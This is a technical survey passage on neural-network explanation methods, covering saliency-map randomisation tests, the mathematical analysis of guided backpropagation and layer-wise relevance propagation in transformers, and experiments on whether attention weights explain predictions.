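Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the saliency method. In one place they say that all the methods pass because all the maps changed to some degree, but elsewhere they write that Faster R-CNN fails and that the explanations for SSD are insensitive to the weights. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern over the image both before and after randomisation, which kept SSIM high. No method failed a label test on SSD with sonar images of marine debris.

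Guided backpropagation passes with the top score because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs, and without them the method is identical to the plain gradient. The table is therefore not evidence that guided backpropagation works better on modern networks.

For vision transformers, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) ran a test in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* on HiT, an architecture they designed. An ordinary vision transformer mixes information between image patches in every layer. In HiT, patches send information only to a single classification token, apart from some pooling of neighbouring patches. The score for a class is then a sum of the patches' contributions, which form the saliency map. This design lowers accuracy. The base version gets 75.0% on ImageNet, compared with 83.6% for a standard vision transformer of similar size.

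When Jeanneret and colleagues randomised HiT from the top layer down, the correlation between the original and new maps dropped below 0.5 at the classification layer and then levelled off. They count this as a pass, which is to be expected because HiT's map is its output split into parts. The result does not carry over to gradient maps or attention weights in ordinary vision transformers, because patches mix in those models, unlike in HiT, and researchers compute the maps afterwards.

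### What a pass and a failure license

A method that clearly fails a randomisation test is still unsuitable for some purposes. If guided backpropagation produces the same map of a child's X-ray for a trained network and a random one, the map can't show what the trained network has learned about bones, and a better measure of similarity would not change this. However, the result applies only to the network and kind of image tested, as the espresso and baboon examples show. Before calling a result a failure, a researcher also has to check that the similarity does not come from discarding the signs of the saliency values, from pixels that the baseline forces to zero, or from parts of the network that have not been randomised. The first two problems made integrated gradients look much worse on MNIST than it was.

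Passing a randomisation test supports a much weaker conclusion than failing one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition that even the most naive explanation method should meet. Researchers nevertheless often cite a pass in support of their methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), for example, reports that its maps pass the sanity checks, though it also gives further evidence. The researchers deleted the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trained new classifiers on what was left, and accuracy fell steeply as more pixels were removed.

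A saliency method can also be designed to pass these tests. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) adds a competition between classes to gradient times input. The method computes a map for every class. A pixel with a positive score for the predicted class keeps that score only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a pixel with a negative score keeps it only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero. In a random network every class is equally likely to win a pixel, so with $k$ classes a pixel keeps its score with probability $1/k$. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes the map is then almost blank, and Gupta and Arora got such a map from VGG-19 when they re-initialised any one layer.

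Gupta and Arora's filter removes pixels that support another class more strongly than the predicted one, because they are weak evidence for the prediction. A blank map is also a reasonable result for a random network, which has learned nothing. But in the trained network, the pixels that remain keep their original gradient-times-input scores. The filter made the maps sensitive to the weights, but the test does not show whether the network relied on the remaining pixels. Gupta and Arora suspected that the same trick would let many other methods pass the test.

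In the published version of their critique, *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) also warn that researchers who tune a method's settings to do well in the weight test may end up choosing the noisiest ones. They agree with Adebayo and colleagues that changing the weights should change the explanation, but they would use the test only to decide whether randomisation affects a method's maps. If two methods both pass, in their view, a larger drop in similarity score is not evidence that one gives the better explanation.

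## Mathematical analysis of gradient and relevance methods

A randomisation test can show that a saliency map ignores part of a network, but not why. Several groups have analysed the backward pass mathematically to find the reason. They traced most failures to particular components or propagation rules, but a few of their results hold for almost any network.

### Why convolution draws edges

A single row of pixels is enough to check, with numbers, the explanation that Adebayo and colleagues gave for the edges in maps from random filters. With a filter of three weights, their one-layer network becomes

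$$z_i=w_{-1}x_{i+1}+w_0x_i+w_1x_{i-1},\qquad l(x)=\sum_i\text{ReLU}(z_i)$$

With $a_i$ equal to 1 where $z_i>0$ and 0 elsewhere, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_i}=a_{i-1}w_{-1}+a_iw_0+a_{i+1}w_1$$

Three on-off switches determine the gradient at each pixel, so it can take at most eight values.

A gradient map can mark an edge even when the filter is untrained. For example, the arbitrary filter $(2,-1,-2)$, applied to the pixel row 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, gives positive outputs only at the fourth and fifth positions. The gradient along the row is 0, 0, −2, −3, 1, 2, 0, 0, which is nonzero only around the jump from 1 to 4. Reversing every sign in the filter gives a gradient of 1 in the flat parts and −1, −2, 2, 3 around the jump, so this map also marks the edge.

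Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient give the same map in this example, so it cannot explain why guided backpropagation did worse in the randomisation tests. The two methods differ only where a negative signal comes back to a ReLU, and here the sum sends a signal of 1 back to every ReLU. They give different maps once the layers above send back signals of both signs.

### Guided backpropagation as image recovery

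Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed such a network. It has one convolutional layer with $N$ filters $w_i$, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Let $y_j$ be a patch of the image and $V_{ij}$ the weight that connects filter $i$ at that patch to the chosen class. Up to a constant, guided backpropagation sends this back to the patch:

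$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,V_{ij})\;\mathbf 1(w_i\cdot y_j>0)\;w_i$$

The indicator keeps only filters that have a positive inner product with the patch $y_j$. Random filters are distributed symmetrically around the direction of $y_j$, so averaging many of them cancels their components perpendicular to $y_j$ and leaves a vector that points along it. The factor $\max(0,V_{ij})$ is never negative, so the filters' contributions along $y_j$ cannot cancel each other. With enough filters, the sum is therefore close to a positive multiple of the patch. Putting the patches back in place gives approximately the original image, whichever class the researcher chose.

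Without the $\max$, as in the plain gradient, the weights $V_{ij}$ average to zero and the result is random noise. The deconvolutional network (DeconvNet), the older technique that guided backpropagation replaced, keeps the $\max$ but drops the indicator, so the filters average to zero and the result is again noise. With max-pooling, DeconvNet also recovers the image, though never perfectly. The recorded positions of the maxima mostly belong to filters that responded positively, so they have much the same effect as the missing indicator. This is consistent with the 2014 finding by Springenberg and colleagues that DeconvNet stopped giving recognisable pictures in a CNN without pooling layers.

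The theorem requires many small filters. The number required grows with filter size, and Nie and colleagues estimate that 3 by 3 colour filters need at most about a thousand for an error below 0.1. In a fully connected network each "patch" is the whole image, so the number required is impractically large. With 4,096 hidden units, such a network produced only noise for a photograph of a cat. Even 70,000 units on a shrunken version of the photograph gave a worse picture than a CNN with 64 filters. The clean pictures came from combining the ReLU on the backward pass with the local connections of a CNN.

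For trained networks, they offer an approximate argument rather than a theorem. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges are lost and the recovery is only partial. The weights into two units of VGG-16's first fully connected layer have very similar histograms, from which they infer that the maps for different units, and so for different classes, are nearly the same. That inference is weak, since two units can have the same histogram of weights and still connect to quite different features. Their measurements are better evidence. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation maps for two randomly chosen classes were much closer together than gradient maps were. When a tiny alteration made VGG-16 label a panda as a busby, a kind of fur hat, the gradient map changed greatly but the guided backpropagation map barely changed.

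A map that partially recovers the image can still carry some learned information. Guided backpropagation on a random VGG-16 reproduced every detail of the photograph, but on the trained network the background disappeared. Randomising only the fully connected layers made almost no difference, whereas randomising the convolutional layers brought the background back. The map therefore reflects which patches get through the trained convolutional layers, but very little of how the last layers turn those patches into a class. Yona and Greenfeld later found that training changed the maps, which is compatible with this.

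The 2018 randomisation results had seemed to support a stronger claim, that guided backpropagation maps stay the same even when all learned weights are randomised. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, got different maps and confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which had kept the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical even after randomisation reached the early layers. The stronger claim is therefore unreliable, but the finding that the maps are insensitive to later layers still holds, since Nie's group and Sixt's both found this in their own experiments.

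### Relevance that is only positive

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a much larger family of methods, with a different cause. Many versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) pass back only positive contributions, which gives cleaner maps than the original rule. Unit $i$ receives this share of the relevance of unit $k$ above it:

$$\frac{\max(0,a_iw_{ik})}{\sum_h\max(0,a_hw_{hk})}$$

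The shares for layer $l$ form a matrix $Z_l$, and the map is the product $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n\,r$, where $r$ is the relevance at the output. The matrices have no negative entries, and long products of such matrices tend towards rank one, meaning that all their columns become multiples of a single column $c$. The map is then a multiple of $c$ whatever $r$ is. Software rescales saliency maps before drawing them, so the class that $r$ represents no longer affects the picture.

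A small example shows how fast this happens. Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$Z=\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

Relevance that starts at the first output unit becomes (0.7, 0.3) after one layer, and relevance that starts at the second becomes (0.4, 0.6). After five layers, the two are nearly identical, at about (0.572, 0.428) and (0.570, 0.430). If the matrix has negative entries, the columns of its powers may not converge. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) only rotates and stretches vectors, so the columns of every power stay at right angles.

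The theorem concerns an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, excluding limits with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Real networks have a finite number of layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how far the convergence goes. They passed two random relevance vectors back from the top of a network and computed the cosine similarity between the results, where 1 means the same direction. This test doesn't change the network's weights, so it avoids the dispute over what weight randomisation leaves intact. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified rule they tested. For the purely positive rule, it came within a millionth of 1 even in a six-layer network.

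In a photograph of a cat and a dog, the positive rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" as for "King Charles spaniel". This problem is hard to see in photographs with a single object, because a map of the object looks right whichever class the network predicted.

Guided backpropagation, which is not a linear product of this kind, also converged in the measurements. Sixt and colleagues had only partly empirical reasons to expect PatternAttribution to converge. The original LRP rule, which keeps negative contributions, did not converge, and on ReLU networks it amounts to gradient times input. Among the methods they classed as modified backpropagation, only DeepLIFT did not converge. Its rule for linear layers lets positive and negative relevance mix, and when the researchers removed this mixing, DeepLIFT converged like the rest.

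Practitioners had tried to restore sensitivity to the class by using the original rule in the fully connected layers and one that favors positive contributions in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, the upper layers could then brighten or darken whole regions of the map but could not pick out different details. The propagation rule causes the problem, so changing the architecture does not remove it. Sixt and colleagues expected positive rules to have the same problem on recurrent networks. The argument would also apply to attention weights if a method multiplied them across layers, because they are non-negative too.

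### What normalisation does to conservation

The analyses so far concern methods that alter the gradient. Gradient times input leaves it alone, and in the right kind of network its scores add up to the output. Whether they do depends on how the network responds when all its inputs grow together. A function is homogeneous of degree $d$ if multiplying every input by a positive number $t$ multiplies the output by $t^d$. Differentiating $f(tx)=t^df(x)$ with respect to $t$ and then setting $t=1$ gives Euler's identity:

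$$\sum_i x_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=d\,f(x)$$

In a ReLU network without biases, the gradient-times-input scores add up exactly to the output. This follows from Euler's theorem, because weighted sums and ReLUs are homogeneous of degree 1, and so is any stack of them. For example, $\text{ReLU}(2a-b)$ at $(3,1)$ has gradient $(2,-1)$, so the scores are $6$ and $-1$, and their sum equals the output, $5$. Other components break this equality in different ways.

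| Component | Example | Output | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU without bias | $\text{ReLU}(2a-b)$ at (3, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| ReLU with bias | $\text{ReLU}(2a-b+1)$ at (3, 1) | 6 | 5 |
| Product of two inputs | $ab$ at (2, 3) | 6 | 12 |
| Layer normalisation | third value for (1, 2, 6) | 1.39 | 0 |

Layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, subtracts the mean from a vector of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (1, 2, 6) has mean 3 and standard deviation 2.16, so its third normalised value is $(6-3)/2.16\approx1.39$. For that value, the three inputs have gradient-times-input scores of 0.044, −0.110 and 0.066, which sum to zero. Doubling the vector to (2, 4, 12) doubles both the numerator and the divisor, so the result stays at 1.39. The function is therefore homogeneous of degree 0, and by Euler's identity its scores must sum to zero for every input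 vector, however large the output.

The derivatives are correct, since scaling the vector leaves the output unchanged, but the scores cannot be read as shares of the output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out the effect for the layer as software implements it, with a small constant $\epsilon$ added to the variance to avoid division by zero. If $R(x_i)$ is the relevance of an input to the layer and $R(y_i)$ that of an output,

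$$\sum_iR(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_iR(y_i)$$

With $\epsilon=0.00001$ and the vector above, about two millionths of the relevance passes through the normalisation. This loss does not make the scores of a whole transformer add up to zero, because in many transformers a skip connection carries a block's input around the normalisation, and the relevance on that path is kept.

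CNNs usually have normalisation layers too, but the common kind, batch normalisation, uses a fixed mean and divisor after training. It is then a linear step that researchers can merge into the neighbouring convolution before computing the scores. Layer normalisation cannot be merged this way because it computes a new divisor for each input.

### Attention heads and the repaired rules

Attention also breaks conservation, because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. Ali and colleagues write the output of a head at position $j$ as $y_j=\sum_ix_ip_{ij}$, where $x_i$ is the vector for token $i$ and $p_{ij}$ is the attention weight on that token. They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer. The tokens affect $y_j$ both directly, through $x_i$, and indirectly, through the weights. Under the simplifying assumption that the token vectors and the attention scores before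 softmax average to zero, gradient times input gives the correct total plus an extra term. This term is twice the covariance between the vectors and the scores, projected onto the gradient. It can be zero, but there is no reason to expect that, because the network computes the scores from the same vectors.

To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the divisor in layer normalisation as constants while computing the explanation, which makes both components linear. In practice, a programmer blocks the gradient at those two places and runs ordinary gradient times input. With the divisor fixed at 2.16, the scores for (1, 2, 6) become −0.154, −0.309 and 1.852, which add up to 1.39 as they should.

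The drawback is that the explanation no longer covers how the head computed its weights. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word gets no relevance for doing so. Ali and colleagues chose the rule's constants to make it conserve relevance, so conservation alone does not show that the constants are right.

They therefore also tested how the methods rank parts of an input. For sentences, they began with placeholder tokens, restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest, and tracked the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the probability curve means the method ranked influential words first. They used BERT models for SST-2 and IMDB, which are collections of film reviews, and a graph transformer for the digits, which are MNIST images cut into patches.

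| Order of restoring the input | SST-2 | IMDB | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.324 |
| Last-layer attention weights | 0.712 | 0.708 | 0.862 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights held constant | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| Normalisation divisor held constant | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both held constant | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

Most of the gain comes from the normalisation rule. Holding only the attention weights constant helped a little on SST-2 and hurt a little on IMDB. On digits, conservation was a poor guide to quality. The sums of the gradient-times-input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's output, a severe failure of conservation, yet the method ranked the patches nearly as well as the repaired version did. Conservation matters for reading a score as a share of the output, but readers who only want to know which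 parts matter most may lose little without it.

### AttnLRP and the cost of following the weights

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) wanted to trace relevance through the attention weights as well, back to the queries and keys, which requires rules for softmax and for products.

For softmax they accept a leak. Ali and colleagues had argued that a decomposition should normally leave no remainder, but softmax turns $N$ zeros into $N$ weights of $1/N$, so part of its output does not come from its input at all. Achtibat and colleagues treat that part as a bias. If $s_i$ is the $i$th output of softmax and $R_i$ the relevance that arrives there, the input $x_i$ receives

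$$R_i^{\text{in}}=x_i\Big(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Big)$$

For the inputs (1, 0), softmax gives 0.731 and 0.269. If the first output receives all of the relevance (1 unit), the first input receives $1\times(1-0.731)=0.269$, the second receives nothing, and the remaining 0.731 goes to the bias. For this layer, the rule is the same as gradient times input. Two networks with identical attention weights can get different explanations under this rule, because adding 1 to both inputs leaves the softmax output unchanged but changes the relevance they receive to 0.538 and −0.269.

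For a product, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. In the example of $ab$, each factor now gets 3 instead of 6, which removes the double counting. For linear layers in vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also switched to another LRP rule that reduces noise. This change was unnecessary for language models, so the choice of rule depended on the application as well as the architecture.

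*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that LRP's equal split between multiplied factors depends on the order of multiplication. For example, a network that computes $(2\times3)\times4=24$ assigns 12 to the last factor and 12 to the bracket, which gives scores of 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes $2\times(3\times4)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. The two networks compute the same function, and setting any one factor to zero removes the whole 24 in both. The problem in attention is a new case of an objection that Sundararajan and colleagues made to LRP in 2017, that equivalent networks should get equal explanations.

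You et al. confirmed that AttnLRP's scores can depend on the order in which matrix products are computed, even when the output does not. They tested small attention networks without softmax, using identical weights and both orders of multiplication. The scores from the two orders had a correlation of 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1 for integrated gradients. The same experiment isn't possible with ordinary attention, because the softmax between the products prevents them from being reordered.

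In this example, gradient times input gives each factor a score of 24, regardless of order. Each score matches the effect of removing that factor, but the scores add up to 72, three times the output, as Euler's identity requires for a homogeneous function of degree 3. No method can both match the removal effects and produce scores that add up to the output here. In a comparison on BERT by You and colleagues, which removed words one at a time, the simpler rule that holds attention constant agreed with the removal effects better than AttnLRP did on SST-2, and about equally well on IMDB.

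In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) describe what such methods hold constant. LRP with the repaired rules fixes both the attention weights and the normalisation divisor, while AttnLRP fixes only the divisor. A third method, ALTI-Logit, fixes both. It also assigns a contribution to each feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, but does not trace that contribution back to the words. Each method's scores add up to the output, apart from biases, but the methods give different results about which words matter. The best method differed between families of language models, which Arras and colleagues could not explain, since the models have mostly similar components.

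*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that take both images and text, and omits the bias term. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies the rules to basic operations. It passes relevance through the graph of operations that software records for computing gradients, so a new kind of layer does not need a new rule.

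### Limits that better rules cannot remove

All these repairs divide one output among the parts of one input. Many users also want each word's score to predict what the model would do if the words changed. The simplest model that allows this is additive, meaning that every word has a fixed score and the output is the sum of those scores. Leemann et al. (2025), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that transformers cannot represent additive models.

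A transformer that has no position information and averages its final token vectors illustrates the obstacle. If the input is one word repeated, every attention head averages identical vectors, so the output is the same for one copy as for ten. An additive model would give ten copies ten times the score. The difficulty arises because attention weights sum to one, so a network that simply added up its word vectors would not have it. Leemann et al. propose a substitute called SLALOM, which gives each word two numbers, a value and a weight in a softmax average. Under their theorem, a method such as AttnLRP can still split a single output into shares, but those shares cannot serve as fixed word scores from one sentence to the next.

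Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for any moderately rich class of models, attribution methods that are complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at telling how a model behaves near the input. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear.

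Three functions of one number illustrate the reason: $x/2$, $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ and $2x-3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1)$. All three equal 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=2$, so any complete method must give the input a score of 1. But a small increase in $x$ from there raises the output of the first function, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third. A network needs only a few ReLUs to compute any of them, so the problem can arise in a CNN as easily as in a transformer.

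These worst-case results prove that misleading models exist in the class, but not how often training produces one. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It gives the correct slope in all three examples, though it can be a poor guide to larger changes. The theorem does not directly cover relevance propagation either, because relevance scores depend on both the function and how the network computes it. But relevance propagation scores features one at a time, and You et al. cite an earlier proof that no such method can faithfully explain polynomials with correlated inputs. Such polynomials include the products that attention computes. This is a reason to score groups of features together. Bilodeau et al. recommend starting from a specific question, such as whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output, and answering it by running the model repeatedly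 on altered inputs.

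## Experiments that change the attention weights

Researchers can test whether attention weights explain a prediction by running a trained network up to its attention layer, replacing the weights, and letting the output layer finish the calculation. If the original weights explained the prediction, a very different set should change it. Jain and Wallace (2019) made this one of their two requirements for treating attention as an explanation. The other was that heavily weighted words should also rank high on independent measures of importance. Attention in their BiLSTMs met neither requirement consistently. It came much closer in a simple encoder that processes each word separately, which suggests that the BiLSTMs failed partly because they mix information across words.

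### Attention against two other measures

Jain and Wallace used twelve datasets. Seven were two-way classification tasks on film reviews, tweets, news texts and hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. Four were question-answering tasks, three of them from bAbI, which consists of tiny artificial stories with questions that take one, two or three facts to answer. The last was SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

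They compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. One was the size of the gradient at that word. The other, leave-one-out, deletes the word, runs the network again and records how far the predicted probabilities move. For the distance between two predictions they used total variation distance,

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)=\frac12\sum_i|\hat y_{1i}-\hat y_{2i}|$$

which for two classes is just the change in the probability of either one. To compare rankings they used Kendall's $\tau$. It takes every pair of words and subtracts the share that the two measures order differently from the share they order alike, so identical rankings get 1 and unrelated rankings get about 0.

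They then replaced the BiLSTM with their non-recurrent averaging encoder, which passes each word's vector through one linear layer and a ReLU. The attention layer on top stayed the same. The table gives the mean $\tau$ between attention and each measure.

| Dataset | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST film reviews, negative | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.34 |
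| IMDB film reviews, negative | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 20 Newsgroups, baseball | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Anemia, acute | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| CNN questions | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI 2 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The averaging encoder had the higher correlation on every dataset. The gap was widest on bAbI 2 and narrowest on SNLI, where the averaging encoder's correlation was 0.53 to 0.59 and the other encoder's was 0.36 to 0.42.

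Some of this gap follows from the calculus. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed while computing the gradient, so the gradient at word $t$ is, up to a factor shared by all words,

$$\sum_{s=1}^{T}\alpha_s\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t}$$

In the averaging encoder, $h_s$ depends on word $t$ only when $s=t$, so the sum has a single term. That term contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor, which guarantees some agreement with attention. In a BiLSTM, every state may depend on word $t$, so $\alpha_t$ is only one of many weights in the sum. Leave-one-out scores do not hold the weights fixed, and their correlation with attention was still higher for the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average. The averaging encoder's advantage therefore does not come only from holding the weights fixed in the gradient.

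Two of the most striking rows need caution. On bAbI 2, the averaging encoder's attention agrees well with the gradient, but non-recurrent encoders were markedly worse than the BiLSTM at answering the questions, so the agreement is less valuable than the 0.84 suggests. On 20 Newsgroups, the trouble may lie partly in Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson's correlation, which compares the sizes of the scores, and reported 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.71 on SST, but only 0.16 on bAbI 2, for an ordinary one-directional LSTM. The networks differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the near-zero result on 20 Newsgroups looks sensitive to the choice of measure, while the near-zero result on bAbI 2 does not.

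Jain and Wallace knew about the noise but argued that it should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Yet these two measures agreed with each other better than attention agreed with leave-one-out on every dataset except SNLI. Jain and Wallace did not treat either measure as the ground truth for importance.

### Mixed states

To test the second requirement, Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, kept the hidden states fixed, and took the median change in the output. The change was often small even when one word had held most of the weight. In the film review where "waste" had a large weight, the median change was 0.006.

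An example with two words shows how this can happen. Suppose each hidden state is a single number and the output layer receives their weighted average. If the encoder has mixed the words so thoroughly that the states are 1.00 and 0.98, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give

$$0.9\times1.00+0.1\times0.98=0.998$$

Suppose a model averages two hidden states, 1 and 0.98, with attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Swapping the weights moves the average only from 0.998 to 0.982, which hardly affects the output layer. If the states are 1 and −1, the same swap moves the average from 0.8 to −0.8. The weights are identical in both cases, so whether they matter depends on the states, which a heat map of the weights does not show.

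Mohankumar and colleagues checked whether real hidden states are this similar. They measured the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states in the text, which they call conicity. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, depending on the dataset, and from 0.02 to 0.30 for randomly directed vectors in the same space. They then trained LSTMs with an added penalty on conicity. On SST, conicity fell from 0.68 to 0.20 and accuracy fell from 81.8% to 80.0%.

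Shuffling the weights changed the output far more in these more diverse networks. Mohankumar and colleagues kept the recurrence and changed only how similar the states were, so this is good evidence that similar states, rather than recurrence itself, had limited the effect of shuffling. The weights also moved to different words. On Yelp reviews, an ordinary LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention to punctuation, which makes up 11% of the tokens, and the penalty reduced that share of attention to 3.1%.

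Diverse hidden states can still contain information about other words, though. In "not a good film", the state at "good" could be very different from its neighbours and still encode the "not".

### Erasing weights until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) tested only whether the attention weights rank the states correctly, which is an easier test to pass than whether each state represents its word. To erase a state, they set its weight to zero and rescaled the others to sum to one. They used reviews and questions with five or ten possible classes so that a changed decision would be easy to recognise.

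Erasing the most heavily weighted item usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, which is mildly encouraging. But in recurrent networks whose final attention layer is over sentences, 84 to 90% of documents kept the same predicted class after either erasure, even though that layer typically covered ten or fewer sentences. Serrano and Smith think this is because documents often contain several sentences that would each be enough to classify them.

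They next erased items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. With a good ranking, this should take few erasures. Ranking by attention usually took fewer erasures than a random order, but often took more than ranking by the derivative of the decision with respect to each weight. For every network with an encoder, the derivative ranking took fewer erasures than the attention ranking in at least 1.6 times as many documents as the reverse.

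With a linear output layer, the score is $\theta\cdot h_\alpha=\sum_t\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the state $h_t$ enters the average, and $\theta\cdot h_t$ determines how strongly that state raises or lowers the score. A state with a large weight therefore has little effect on the score if $\theta\cdot h_t$ is near zero.

Serrano and Smith also varied how far the encoder could carry information. Their recurrent encoder covered the whole text, a convolutional one reached two words to either side, and a third version had no encoder. In networks that weigh words directly, the recurrent version's decision often did not change until most of the words, sometimes hundreds, had been removed. The convolutional version's decision changed much sooner, and that of the version without an encoder sooner still. Accuracy on Yelp was 62.3% with the recurrent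 encoder, 60.7% with the convolutional one and 58.2% without an encoder.

Random erasure also worked faster without an encoder, so fast changes alone do not show that attention weights are good explanations. Comparing the rankings is more informative. Without an encoder, ranking by attention generally did as well as ranking by the derivative or better, though ranking by the product of the two was often better still. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's comparison of encoders, which used different datasets and a different kind of test.

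### Searching for weights that leave the output alone

Shuffling tries other weights at random. Jain and Wallace also searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction as it was. If $\hat\alpha$ are the network's own weights and $\tilde\alpha$ the replacements, the search solves

$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \text{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

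The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. The prediction could change by at most $\epsilon=0.01$ in classification and 0.05 in question answering.

For many texts, the search came close to the maximum difference in weights. In the "waste" review, it moved the emphasis from that word to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01, which is firmly negative. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map of either is misleading. The clearest exception was the diabetes task, where large changes to the weights usually changed the output if the network had predicted diabetes, probably because those predictions depend on a few telltale words.

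The search is weaker evidence than the shuffling because it can succeed even when the states don't mix information from different words. Take three words whose states are 1, 0.5 and 0. Weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an average of 0.5, and so do weights of 0, 1 and 0. The two sets put weight on entirely different words, although each state may represent its own word perfectly. In a typical IMDB review, the search has 179 weights to adjust and only one number to match, so it would be surprising if it failed.

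### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

The best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019), centers on this freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter find the correlation experiments convincing and share the worry that people misuse attention maps, but they object to the experiments with replacement weights on two grounds.

First, a trained component computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network learned its parameters alongside that component. Jain and Wallace bypassed it and picked new weights separately for each text, so they never showed that any single network would produce such weights. Second, an explanation isn't wrong just because another one exists. Wiegreffe and Pinter see attention as offering *an* explanation of a prediction, not the only one.

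Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on six of the classification tasks. One test freezes the attention weights at equal values during training. If the network does just as well, the task never needed attention, and experiments on the weights can reveal little. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. With equal weights, F1 fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped both of these news tasks, remarking that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the two has the starkest gap between encoders among Jain and Wallace's classification tasks.

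Another test measured how much attention varies between ordinary networks, using eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting point. The attention weights were fairly stable on SST. They already differed widely on the negative class of the diabetes task, so finding very different weights there through a search is less impressive.

The third test moves the attention weights from the BiLSTM to a simpler network. This token-level network is essentially Jain and Wallace's averaging encoder, except that it combines the words using weights from elsewhere. In the table, "adversary" means a network that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to make similar predictions with different attention.

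| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, its own learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| BiLSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Token-level, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Token-level, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Token-level, the BiLSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
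| Token-level, the adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On IMDB, the token-level network does as well as the BiLSTM when it uses the BiLSTM's attention weights, but its score drops to 0.700 when it uses the adversary's. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that learned attention picks out words that are informative on their own and that adversarial attention does not. Anemia is the exception, which they attribute partly to the fact that its adversary stayed closer to the original weights.

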